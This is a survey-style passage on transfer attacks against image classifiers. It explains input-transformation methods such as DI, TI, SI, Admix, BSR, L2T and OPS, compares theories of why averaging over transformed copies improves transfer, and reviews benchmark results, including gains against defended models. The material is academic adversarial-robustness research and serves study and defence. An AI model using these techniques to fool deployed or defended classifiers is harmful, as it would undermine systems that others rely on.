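Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied random transformations specifically to make perturbations transfer between classifiers. They borrowed the idea from data augmentation, the practice of training a network on randomly resized, cropped or rotated photographs so that it does not overfit. Their method, Diverse Inputs (DI), adds a random resize and some padding to the iterative attack. With momentum, it starts from the original image and a running total of zero, then works as follows:

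1. Decide at random whether to transform the current image, with probability p. If not, go straight to step 4.
2. Draw a whole number r from 299 to 329 and resize the image to r × r pixels.
3. Place the resized image at a random position in a frame of 330 × 330 pixels and fill the border with zeros.
4. Run the surrogate on the result and compute the loss for the correct label.
5. Backpropagate through the network, then through the padding and resizing, to get a gradient for the original 299 × 299 pixels.
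6. Use this gradient to update the running total and the image, then clip, as in MI-FGSM.
7. Return to step 1 with a new draw until the planned number of steps is complete.

The resizing and padding affect only the gradients. The finished adversarial image is 299 × 299, and the target model receives it without any transformation.

Step 5 distinguishes this method from perturbing a resized copy. Padding is easy to reverse, because the border contains no original pixels and the attack can discard its gradient. Resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, and backpropagation sends the gradient back with the same weights. Suppose resizing turns two neighbouring pixels, a and b, into three: a, the average of a and b, and b. If the surrogate's gradient for the three new pixels is 1, 4 and −2, then a receives 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 and b receives ½ × 4 − 2 = 0, so the attack would increase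 a and leave b unchanged.

Xie and colleagues set p to 0.5, the budget to 15, the step size to 1 and the momentum decay factor μ to 1, and ran about 19 steps. They tested on 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly, so the error rate without an attack was zero. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding DI to the momentum attack raised the success rate from 36.6% to 63.9% on Inception-v4 and from 27.5% to 47.9% on a 152-layer ResNet. The rate on the surrogate stayed at 99.9%. On an adversarially trained network, the rate rose only from 4.7% to 7.0%.

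The paper's main result comes from tests on defences and baseline models entered in a 2017 competition. DI with momentum had an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the competition. Three of the six models tested were also among the eight surrogates, so these averages understate the gain on models the attack had not used. On the other three, the average rose from about 36% to 51%. The biggest gain was against a defence that applies random resizing and padding, because the attack had in effect been optimised against that same transformation.

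At probability p = 0, the method is the plain momentum attack, and at p = 1 it never computes a gradient on the untransformed image. When Xie and colleagues increased p in an attack on several surrogates at once, success on held-out models rose and success on the surrogates fell.

### One draw per step, or several copies?

DI draws only one transformation per step, from more than 10,000 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues list the absence of an averaging step as a difference between DI and EOT, but DI still averages over transformations across its steps.

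With μ = 1, the running total after ten steps is the sum of ten gradients, each computed under its own random draw, and the sign of that sum determines the direction of the next step. Gradient values that appear under most resizes build up, while those that appear under only one tend to cancel out. The sum only roughly matches the average in EOT because the image changes a little between draws, the first few steps combine few draws, and dividing each gradient by its size gives every draw equal weight regardless of how steep the loss was.

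Some averaging happens even without momentum, because upward and downward steps at the same pixel partly cancel in the perturbation. This may be why DI also helped the plain iterative attack, which has no momentum, raising its success rate on Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%.

An attack can also average the gradients from several transformed copies at every step, as EOT does. This gives a steadier gradient from the first step, but each copy needs its own forward and backward pass through the surrogate. Ten steps with 40 copies each take 400 gradient computations, compared with 10 for one copy per step. A graphics processor can handle the copies in parallel, which saves time but uses more memory.

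Extra copies also bring diminishing returns if they resemble each other. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) treats the number of copies as the size of an implicit ensemble and compares methods at the same number. Otherwise, a new transformation may look better than an old one only because its attack averaged more gradients. The paper reports running time and memory separately.

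### Translation invariance: replacing many shifts with one kernel

For small shifts, there is a way to avoid computing the copies at all. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted a perturbation that works on an image and on slightly shifted versions of it. Their main targets were defended models, such as adversarially trained ones, which appeared to base their predictions on different regions of the picture from ordinary networks. The translation-invariant method (TI) maximises a weighted sum of losses:

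Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j pixels along the other, where i and j each range from −k to k. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. Computing the weighted average directly takes (2k + 1)² gradients per step, or 225 when k = 7.

The shortcut takes three moves. The gradient of the sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Each of those gradients belongs to a shifted image, so the chain rule shifts it back by the same amount in the opposite direction:

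Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ( ∇J at the shifted image )

Now assume that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is nearly the same array of numbers as the gradient at the unshifted one. The attack then needs only one gradient, which it copies, shifts and averages:

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ( ∇J(x′) ) = W ∗ ∇J(x′)

The star stands for convolution, which replaces each number in the gradient with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. This blurs the gradient before the attack uses it. The grid of weights W is called the kernel. For example, on a single row of pixels, a kernel with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns a gradient that alternates between +3 and −3 into zeros, but leaves a long run of +3 unchanged. It removes changes from one pixel to the next and keeps patterns that span many pixels, much like the frequency filter of Yuan and colleagues.

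The shortcut assumes that the gradient stays roughly in place when the image shifts, which is somewhat doubtful. Dong and colleagues base this assumption on the idea that convolutional networks recognise an object wherever it appears, at least for shifts of up to 10 pixels. They checked that the loss, averaged over 1,000 images, varies smoothly over such shifts. But the loss can be stable even when the gradient moves. If shifting the image did not change the loss at all, shifting it by five pixels would also shift its gradient by five pixels. Shifting every gradient back would then produce the same array each time, so the average would equal the original gradient, with no blurring. TI is probably best understood as a smoothing method that experiments support, rather than as an accurate average over shifts.

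The experiments support this. In a momentum attack with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, a 15 × 15 kernel raised the success rate on one adversarially trained network from 9.5% to 25.8%, and each step required one gradient and one convolution. Success rates against the defended models rose with kernel size up to about 15 × 15, then levelled off. For ordinary networks, Dong and colleagues used a 7 × 7 kernel.

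Kernels that give less weight to larger shifts did better than uniform ones, and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel became the default. TI combines easily with DI. The combined attack transforms the image at random, computes the gradient with respect to the original pixels, and blurs that gradient before adding it to the running total.

### Scale invariance and Admix

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, averaged over changes in brightness. Their scale-invariant method (SI) multiplies pixel values and leaves the size of the image alone, so "scale" means something different here from what it means in the segmentation experiments. At each step the attack computes

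ḡ = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ J(xₜ / 2ⁱ, y), for i = 0, 1, …, m − 1

and uses ḡ where the momentum attack would use a single gradient. With m = 5, a pixel value of 200 appears in the five copies as 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5. The copies are the same fractions at every step, so SI involves no random draw. Because the gradient is with respect to xₜ, the chain rule also divides the contribution of each copy by 2ⁱ. The darkest copy therefore counts for one sixteenth as much as the original unless the surrogate's gradient is larger there.

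Lin and colleagues call a transformation T loss-preserving if it barely changes the loss, so that J(T(x), y) ≈ J(x, y). They then treat f(T(x)) as a new model obtained without training. To test whether darkening an image preserves the loss, they multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0 and measured the average loss on four networks. The loss was stable from 0.1 to 1.3. The fifth copy in their attack uses a factor of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the smallest value they tested.

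Admix keeps these darkened copies and mixes a little of another photograph into each one. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, first tried mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels. Used in an attack, it lowered the success rate on the surrogate from 100% to 71.8% and barely helped transfer, with the rate on Inception-v4 going from 43.6% to 44.2%. They suspected that the second image contributed too much, and that blending the labels brought in gradients for the wrong category. Admix therefore adds only a small fraction, η, of the second image and keeps the original label:

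ḡ = (1 / (m₁ · m₂)) · Σ_z Σᵢ ∇ₓ J( (xₜ + η · z) / 2ⁱ, y )

Each z is one of m₂ images drawn at random from other categories, and i runs from 0 to m₁ − 1. The paper's settings are η = 0.2, m₁ = 5 and m₂ = 3. With these settings, a pixel that is 100 in the original and 200 in the added image is 140 in the mixture, and its values in the five scaled copies are 140, 70, 35, 17.5 and 8.75. When η = 0, Admix is the same as SI.

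The methods differ considerably in cost at these settings:

| Method | Change to the image | Gradients per step | Gradients in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 1 | 10 |
| DI | random resizing and padding | 1 | 10 |
| TI | small shifts, approximated by a kernel | 1 | 10 |
| SI | five brightness levels | 5 | 50 |
| Admix | five brightness levels, three added images | 15 | 150 |

Zhao and colleagues point out that papers introducing multi-copy attacks, including SI and Admix, compared them directly with single-copy versions of earlier methods.

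### What a transformation must satisfy

The attack has to backpropagate a gradient through the transformation. Resizing, padding, shifting, darkening and adding another image all make each new pixel value a weighted sum of old ones, so their gradients are exact and take little compute. Athalye and colleagues expressed three-dimensional rendering in the same form. For a fixed pose, each pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface plus a constant, and they modified a renderer to output the weights.

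JPEG compression is harder because it rounds numbers, and the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Arnab and colleagues got around this with a straight-through estimator. The attack compresses the image when it computes the loss, then backpropagates as though the compression had changed nothing. Averaging ten of these approximate gradients per step was enough to overcome most of the protection that random JPEG compression gave the segmentation network.

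The surrogate must also still classify the transformed image correctly, a condition Zhao and colleagues set for classifiers. If resizing or darkening alone makes the surrogate mistake a cat for a dog, the attack uses that gradient to change an answer that is already wrong. The loss-preserving condition in SI is stricter, since the loss can rise substantially before the answer changes. Neither condition has to hold for every random transformation. In EOT's flat-image test, Inception-v3 classified only 70.0% of the unperturbed images correctly under random transformations, and the attack still succeeded.

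A transformation can meet both requirements and still be useless, because averaging changes nothing if every copy gives the same gradient. A helpful transformation leaves the label unchanged but disrupts the perturbation. For example, the random JPEG compression, blurring and colour changes that Arnab and colleagues tested altered the network's score on clean images by at most about 2%, but greatly weakened ordinary perturbations.

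The range of transformations also needs a limit, because a perturbation generally needs a larger budget to survive more of them. In the extreme case described by Athalye and colleagues, the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, and no perturbation can survive it. Success on one kind of change also doesn't guarantee success on another. In the segmentation experiments, perturbations optimised for JPEG compression or blurring worked poorly on greyscale images and images with random colour changes.

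## Why does averaging over transformations raise transfer?

Averaging over resized or shifted copies of an image should make a perturbation less dependent on one exact view of it. Why this should also make the perturbation less dependent on one model is less obvious, because every copy passes through the same surrogate. Most transfer attacks rest on intuition rather than theory, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) complain in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. There are several competing intuitions about why averaging helps transfer. They overlap a good deal but lead to different expectations about which transformations should help and when extra copies should stop helping.

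### Overfitting to one model

Xie and colleagues based DI on the idea that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate. In this analogy, the perturbation corresponds to the trained weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the target to the test data. Random input transformations correspond to data augmentation.

If the analogy holds, transformations should make the attack slightly worse on the surrogate and better on other networks. A small loss would not show with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, because the success rate on it was already so close to 100%. The rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 started slightly lower. When Xie and colleagues used that network as the surrogate and added DI to the momentum attack, the success rate on it fell from 98.4% to 96.1%, while the rate on Inception-v4 rose from 45.9% to 67.4%.

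A second check is to vary the number of iterations. Extra iterations can lower the transfer of momentum attacks, but Zhao and colleagues found that attacks in the other categories, including input transformations, had not converged after the few iterations that earlier papers allowed. One would expect augmentation to slow fitting and reduce overfitting in this way.

Mirrored photographs help a network in training because new photographs will show dogs facing both ways. The analogy is incomplete because the target model usually does not resize or shift its input, so it isn't clear why a perturbation that survives resizing should work better on it. Xie and colleagues argued that simple transformations often make adversarial images harmless, so the transformed images are hard cases worth optimising on. That explains why optimising on them improves the perturbation, but not why the improvement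 transfers to another network.

### A transformed input as a new model

Lin and colleagues treat a loss-preserving transformation as part of the model, which they call "model augmentation". On this view, averaging over ten transformations would resemble attacking ten models at once.

How different are these models? Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take up the question in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, the retitled revision of the paper on block stretch and shrink. They split the surrogate into a front end h, the early layers that first encode the image, and a remainder g, so that a copy with transformation Tᵢ goes through

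g( h( Tᵢ(x′) ) )

The weights in g and h are the same for every copy, so the copies' gradients differ only because of the transformation and how the early layers respond to it. If two copies look different to a person but produce nearly the same response in the early layers, their gradients will also be nearly the same, and the second copy adds little to the average.

Each transformed copy can be described mathematically as a new model, but success rates suggest that these models remain closely related. The attack in the paper stretches and shrinks parts of the image, tilts the whole image in perspective, and averages over 21 transformed copies per step. With ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, as the surrogate, it fooled the convolutional ResNet-50 on 95.6% of images and the vision transformer PiT on 76.4%. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, the rates were 80.4% on ResNet-50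 and 89.3% on PiT. If transformed copies were as varied as separately trained models, the choice of surrogate should matter less than this.

### Cancelling what varies between copies

Another explanation does not rely on new models. If part of the surrogate-specific content in the gradient changes from one transformed copy of the input to the next, averaging the gradients cancels that part and leaves a larger proportion of the content that other models share.

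A toy calculation shows how far this can go. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that the gradient from each copy is the sum of three parts:

- a shared part of length 1, which points in the same direction as the target's gradient;
- a surrogate-specific part of length 1, which survives every transformation;
- a varying part with squared length 8, which is independent from copy to copy.

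All the parts are perpendicular to one another, including the varying parts of different copies. Averaging n copies leaves the first two parts as they are and reduces the squared length of the third to 8/n. The squared length of the average is therefore 1 + 1 + 8/n, and its cosine with the target's gradient is

cos θ = 1 / √(2 + 8/n)

| Copies averaged | Squared length of varying part | Cosine with target's gradient |
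|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.71 |

Going from one copy to eight raises the cosine by 0.26, and adding more copies can raise it by at most another 0.13. In the earlier linear example, the target changed its answer only if the cosine exceeded 0.5, so a perturbation from eight copies would change the answer but one from a single copy would not.

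Only a different transformation can raise the limit of 0.71. If a wider range of changes made half of the surviving part (by squared length) vary between copies, the limit would rise to 0.82. But if a harsher transformation distorted the image enough to shrink the shared part to length 0.5 and left the other parts unchanged, the limit would fall to 0.45, which is worse than the result from four copies of the milder transformation.

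Real attacks recompute the gradient at every step and keep only its signs, so their results are unlikely to match these exact values. The shape of the curve can still be compared with the success rates that Liu, Ye and colleagues report for 10 to 101 copies per step, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. In the toy calculation, going from 37 copies to 101 brings a little over half the gain of going from 10 to 17. The curve flattens even faster for SIA, an attack that applies a different transformation to each region of the image. Its success on a vision transformer rose by 5.2 points from 10 to 17 copies (from 40.0% to 45.2%) and by 1.4 points from 37 to 101 (from 50.5% to 51.9%). For OPS, which draws on many kinds of transformation and also perturbs the image, success on the transformer CaiT rose by 9.4 and 8.6 points over the same intervals, reaching 82.6% with no sign of a plateau. A wider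 mixture of changes would leave less of the surrogate-specific part intact, which may be why OPS keeps improving. The comparison is only rough because success rates are not proportional to cosines.

A sharper test is to average over copies that differ only by random noise, with no resizing or shifting, as variance tuning (VT) does. In Wang and colleagues' formula, VT takes the average gradient over random points near the current image, subtracts the gradient at the image itself, and adds the difference to the gradient used for the next update. The attack therefore roughly follows the neighbourhood average. If cancellation accounts for most of the benefit, VT should do nearly as well as DI.

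It comes fairly close. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues measured these success rates on four undefended targets:

| Target | PGD (no averaging) | VT | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| VGG-19 | 72.7 | 92.5 | 99.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 21.2 | 35.9 | 36.9 |

VT achieved between 75% and 94% of DI's improvement over PGD, depending on the target, so much of the gain doesn't seem to require geometric change. Earlier work on the loss surface fits this result. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025), Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that local roughness in the surrogate's loss harms transfer, and Yang and colleagues later derived a lower bound on transfer that depends on how smooth the models are and how similar their gradients are.

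### Flatter maxima

The average of several gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so an attack that averages gradients climbs a smoothed version of the loss surface, where narrow peaks are mostly flattened. In this sense, cancelling noise and seeking flat peaks describe the same calculation, and the VT result supports both explanations.

The flat-maximum hypothesis is that averaging also leads the attack to a perturbed image around which the loss stays high. A target whose loss surface is slightly displaced from the surrogate's will then probably also have a high loss at that image. If the image were on a sharp peak, the same displacement could put it in a region of low loss. The idea comes from training, where some researchers think that networks generalise better if small changes to their weights barely affect the loss.

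Two papers give direct evidence that adversarial images transfer better when the loss around them is flatter. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) penalized large gradients near the perturbed image in I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, which improved transfer for both. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared attacks that modify the gradient update, such as MI-FGSM and reverse adversarial perturbation. It measured the slope of the loss around the finished images and the standard deviation of the loss across the surrounding region. Images in flatter regions transferred much better, and the standard deviation predicted transfer better than the slope did.

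The first of these studies gives stronger evidence about cause because it changed the objective and observed the result. However, neither result concerns resizing or shifting. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes the pixel values along every edge, often by far more than the perturbation budget. A loss that stays high under such shifts is flat along a few long paths through image space, but it may not be flat in every direction close to the image.

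Flatness alone can't be enough for transfer. When a network classifies a photograph correctly with great confidence, the loss around that photograph is often flat but close to zero, so the photograph doesn't fool the network. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) makes the general point that an attack has to preserve the "maxima" as well as the flatness.

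Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion by mathematics in *Transferability Bound Theory*. They define D as the target's loss minus the surrogate's loss and bound its expected square after the perturbation:

average of D² ≤ model difference + slope term + curvature term

The slope and curvature terms describe the surrogate around the perturbed image and shrink as that region becomes flatter. The model difference depends on how much the two models' losses and gradients differ on clean images, and flatness does not reduce it. Fan and colleagues conclude that flatter adversarial images do not necessarily transfer better. Their proof assumes, among other things, a small perturbation and a surrogate built like a ResNet.

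They also argue that the model difference is usually small, because both models do well on clean images. This argument is more convincing for the losses than for the gradients. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of different models on ImageNet are nearly perpendicular. The squared length of the difference between two such gradients is roughly the sum of their squared lengths, so the difference is small only if both gradients are short.

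Zheng and colleagues derive a different bound, which separates more of the explanations. (They speak of flat minima because they give the attack's loss the opposite sign.) Risk here means the average failure of the attack, so lower is better for the attacker:

target risk ≤ surrogate risk + sharpness + discrepancy / c₁ + c₂r + sampling term

Sharpness is the largest increase in risk within a set distance of the perturbed image. The discrepancy measures how differently the surrogates and the targets respond to images that already fool the surrogates. The number r is an upper bound on the surrogate risk, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The sampling term shrinks as the attack uses more surrogate models.

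If we count each transformed copy as one draw from a family of surrogates, the bound has the same structure as the toy calculation. Adding copies reduces the sampling term towards zero, but the discrepancy stays the same unless the attacker changes the family. The bound is a poor guide to actual success rates. For 20 surrogates, a colour image 224 pixels square, a budget of 16/255 and a neighbourhood of radius 1, the sampling term alone exceeds 2, although the risk cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful for identifying which quantities could matter, but their relative importance has to be measured by experiment.

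### Spreading the attack over the image

The remaining explanation concerns where in the picture the perturbation is concentrated. In this literature, an attention map is a heat map of the regions that most influenced a network's output. Two networks may both recognise a dog, one mainly from its head and the other from its legs and coat. A perturbation concentrated on the head may fool only the first network.

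The Block Shuffle and Rotation attack is based on this argument. It cuts the image into blocks, rearranges them and rotates each one slightly. According to Liu, Ye and colleagues, the rearranged copies shift the surrogate's attention to different places, so the averaged gradient covers more of the object. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) adds that transforming the whole image may not change the model's attention effectively, which would favour methods that transform each block separately.

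A recent result counts against the stronger form of this claim. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) tilt the whole image as though the camera had moved, without cutting it up. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they report a higher average success rate than for Block Shuffle and Rotation, so block-wise changes are evidently not necessary for strong transfer. The weaker form could still be true, because perspective changes might also redirect attention. But it is hard to separate from the other explanations, because a copy that shifts the surrogate's attention will normally also have a different gradient. A fair test would have to compare transformations that vary the gradient equally but shift attention by different amounts.

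### Does more variety mean more transfer?

Most of these explanations suggest that the copies should differ from one another. Zhao and colleagues tried to measure this "input diversity" for five attacks. They recorded how much each attack's transformation changed the surrogate's logit for its top answer (the raw score before conversion to a probability), and averaged the changes over 5,000 images and ten repeated runs.

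| Attack | Average change in top logit |
|---|---|
| DI | 0.23 |
| TI | 0.0017 |
| SI | 0.00039 |
| VT | 0.000091 |
| Admix | −0.035 |

When all five attacks used the same number of copies, DI and TI transferred best and Admix did very poorly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between DI and Admix to diversity, which is high in DI and low in Admix.

The numbers support this less well than they seem to. Admix, the worst attack, ranks last in diversity only because its change is negative. By size of change, it would rank second. Averaging signed changes also hides variety, since a transformation that raised the score by 2 on half the images and lowered it by 2 on the rest would have a measured diversity of zero. VT beat SI on all four undefended targets with less than a quarter of SI's measured diversity. DI's measured diversity is 135 times TI's, but their success rates on DenseNet-121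 were close, at 99.0% and 96.9%.

Even if the rankings matched perfectly, this would only be a correlation across five methods that differ in many other ways. The measure may also be the wrong one, because an attack uses gradients, and a small shift can change the gradient considerably while barely changing the top score. The spread of the gradients across copies would be closer to what the cancellation argument requires.

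Liang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison that varied only the transformation, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a transformer called ConViT as the target. They ordered transformations by degrees of freedom, the number of values needed to specify each one. Shifting an image takes two, an affine change (which can also rotate, stretch and slant it) takes six, and a full perspective change takes eight. Elastic and thin-plate warps, which bend the image like a rubber sheet, take many more.

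More flexible transformations don't always improve transfer more. The momentum attack alone fooled ConViT on 13.7% of images. Adding affine changes raised this to 41.3% and perspective changes to 49.3%, but the more flexible thin-plate and elastic warps raised it only to 37.5% and 23.0%. Liang and colleagues conjecture that global transformations keep gradient directions stable because they preserve the object's geometry, while free warping disrupts those directions. In the toy calculation, this corresponds to a transformation that shrinks the shared part. The experiment used only one pair of models, and it doesn't fully isolate the effect of geometry, because a flexible warp may also change the image more or less strongly than a rigid one.

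Liu, Ye and colleagues tested the more specific idea that variety helps when the surrogate and the target respond to it in similar ways. For each of 1,000 photographs, they fed 21 transformed copies into ResNet-18 and a vision transformer and recorded how much each copy changed the early layers' response compared with the original. They then computed the difference between these changes for every pair of copies, which gave one table of distances per network. The gap is the average difference between the two tables, and the correlation measures whether the same pairs of copies are similar in both networks.

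The paper's own attack had the smallest gap of the six tested, 0.055, and also transferred best from ResNet-18 to the vision transformer, with a success rate of 69.1%. Among the other attacks, the gap predicted transfer poorly. SIA had a gap of 0.116 and succeeded on 47.0% of images, while DeCoWA, an attack that warps the image, had a larger gap of 0.193 but succeeded on 53.7%. The correlation was a better predictor. It was 0.80 for SIA, 0.87 for DeCoWA, 0.92 for the paper's own attack and 0.93 for OPS, which succeeded on 58.3%, so it ranks the four attacks in order of success except that the top two are swapped. Four attacks are far too few to settle the matter, but measuring agreement between networks on which copies are alike seems more promising than measuring variety on the surrogate alone.

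## Which transformations help most, and how much of the reported progress is real?

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes 19 attacks that transform the image before taking a gradient. DI, the earliest, has an average success rate of 49.6%, and OPS, the best, has 91.2%. Part of that increase comes from better transformations and part from computing more gradients, which would have helped DI too. To separate the two, we need to know what each attack does to the image and how many gradients it computes.

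### The ranking in the 2026 benchmark

The table below uses the benchmark's usual settings, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and MI-FGSM as the base attack. The published averages cover 13 models: ResNet-50 itself, seven other standard networks and five defences. Every average includes ResNet-50's attack success rate, which is always above 92%, although fooling ResNet-50 involves no transfer. The last column averages the published rates for only the seven other standard networks.

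| Attack | Change to the image | All 13 models (%) | Seven standard targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| TI | small shifts, approximated by a kernel | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| DI | resizing and padding | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Admix | brightness levels, added images | 56.6 | 61.1 |
| SSA | random changes to frequencies | 68.7 | 75.6 |
| SIA | a different change to each block | 71.1 | 81.0 |
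| BSR | shuffled and rotated blocks | 74.0 | 84.5 |
| DeCoWA | elastic warping | 74.4 | 81.8 |
| L2T | learned combinations | 76.4 | 85.5 |
| OPS | random combinations plus noise | 91.2 | 96.5 |

The choice of column matters in a few places. TI falls below the plain momentum attack on the standard targets, so its small advantage overall comes entirely from the defences. BSR overtakes DeCoWA. OPS stays well ahead, but its lead over L2T shrinks from 14.8 points to 11.0. (L2T does better than OPS when the attack has to produce a chosen class.)

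Newer attacks are not always better. ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock all came after DI, yet they average between 39.7% and 41.8% over the 13 models. Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason such results get published is that several papers compared new transformations with attacks that only modify the gradient update, which are often weaker, instead of with other transformations.

### What the later attacks do to the image

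**Frequencies.** The spectrum simulation attack (SSA, listed in the benchmark as SSM) randomly changes the strength of each spatial frequency in the image. It adds Gaussian noise to the current image, applies a discrete cosine transform, multiplies each frequency by its own random factor and converts the result back into pixels. One copy might have broad shading at 70% of its original strength and a fine texture at 130%, while another might have the reverse. The attack averages the gradients from these copies, usually 20. The filter by Yuan and colleagues also works on frequencies, but it removes the same part of every gradient. SSA varies the image instead, so averaging cancels the parts of the gradient that depend on one particular mixture of frequencies.

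*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* presents BSR, which computes gradients on images whose blocks have been shuffled and rotated. Backpropagation reverses the rearrangement, so if a dog's ear ends up in the bottom corner, the gradient computed there goes back to the ear's original pixels. Even before rotation, four blocks can be arranged in 24 ways and nine blocks in 362,880. The structure invariant attack (SIA) transforms each block differently while preserving the overall structure of the image.

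DeCoWA applies a smooth elastic warp to the whole image, which might make a dog's muzzle longer while moving its ears closer together. A constraint on the warp keeps the object recognisable. Unusually, the attack fools VGG-16 more often in the benchmark (98.7% of images) than ResNet-50 (92.6%), the model whose gradients it uses. The overfitting explanation predicts this pattern.

**Learned combinations.** Those attacks fix the kind of transformation in advance. L2T, the method in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), adjusts it while the attack runs. It has a list of candidate operations, each with a probability of being chosen. At every step it draws several sequences of K operations, and the probability of a sequence φ is the product of the probabilities of its operations:

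P(φ) = p(o¹) × p(o²) × … × p(oᴷ)

With ten equally likely operations, any given sequence of two has a probability of 0.01. If the probabilities of two operations rise to 0.3 and 0.2, a sequence of those two has a probability of 0.06. L2T averages the gradients from the transformed copies, updates the image, and updates the probabilities before the next step.

This is a nested optimisation in which the inner problem is to find the best perturbation for given probabilities and the outer problem is to find the best probabilities. Fully solving the inner problem for every candidate set of probabilities would take far too long, so L2T approximates the outer solution with a single step each time. L2T has no access to the target, so it can only learn which operations are useful on the surrogate.

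**Operators and noise.** Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, combined random operators with random noise. Their attack, OPS, does the following at each step:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image without changing it.
2. Draw Nₑ noise patterns. The limit on each pattern's pixel values ranges from half the perturbation budget to three times the budget.
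3. Add each noise pattern to the image, pass the result through Nₚ randomly drawn operators, and compute a gradient for each.
4. Average all Nₚ × Nₑ + 1 gradients and use the average as MI-FGSM would use a single gradient.

With a budget of 16, the noise can change a pixel value by up to 48, but it affects only the gradients and does not appear in the finished image. The basic operators are common data augmentations, the brightness changes from SI, and the resizing and padding from DI. An operator can also be a chain of up to four basic ones. If there were ten basic operators, there would be 10,000 chains of four but only ten of length one, so 90% of draws from the complete list would be chains of four. OPS prevents this by including the same number of operators of each length.

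Guo and colleagues justify OPS by describing the surrogate and the targets as neighbours in a space of possible models, where the distance between two models is the difference in their average loss. By this measure, all accurate classifiers are close together, even if their gradients are unrelated. The argument gives little reason to expect transfer between any particular pair, so the case for OPS depends on its results.

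**Perspective.** In August 2026, Liang and colleagues published their perspective attack. It moves the corners of the image to random positions, each up to 30% of the image's height and width from where it started. A pixel at (u, v) then moves to (u′, v′):

u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

The four corners give two equations each, enough to solve for the eight unknown values of h. The denominator produces the perspective effect. Where it is large, pixels are closer together, as at the far end of a road in a photograph. If h₃₁ and h₃₂ are zero, the denominator is 1 everywhere and the transformation is affine.

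Four corners that move independently almost never produce one of the simpler changes. Liang and colleagues calculate that they form a parallelogram about 1.4 times in 100,000. The attack therefore chooses at random how many corners move freely. It moves all four freely 40% of the time, three 30% of the time, with the fourth completing a parallelogram, and two opposite corners, which define a rectangle, 20% of the time. In the remaining 10% of cases, it shifts the whole image. This mixture raised the average success rate from 80.7% to 82.9%.

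How far the corners can move matters more. The average rose from 76.2% when corners could move by at most 5% of the image's dimensions to 82.9% at 30%, then fell to 78.1% at 45%. This fits the trade-off between variety and distortion in the earlier toy calculation.

### What the extra gradients buy

MI-FGSM, TI and DI compute one gradient per step, and Admix computes 15 at its published settings. Later attacks generally compute more. Liang and colleagues counted the image copies used by several of them and timed the attacks on the same type of graphics card, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and running ten steps. The success rates below are averages over eight undefended models, including ResNet-50. SID resizes the image to several scales, pads it at random and blends parts of it locally.

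| Attack | Copies per step | Seconds per image | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 20 | 0.82 | 76.0 |
| BSR | 20 | 0.73 | 77.1 |
| SID | 20 | 1.22 | 82.2 |
| Perspective | 20 | 0.74 | 82.9 |
| Perspective and SID, mixed | 20 | 0.96 | 85.5 |
| L2T | up to 225 | 8.13 | 90.9 |
| OPS | 200 | 6.31 | 93.2 |

The first five attacks all use 20 copies, so the number of copies cannot explain the 9.5-point gap between the weakest and strongest of them. OPS is 10.3 points better than the perspective attack, but it uses ten times as many copies and takes more than eight times as long. The table does not show how well the perspective attack would do with 200 copies.

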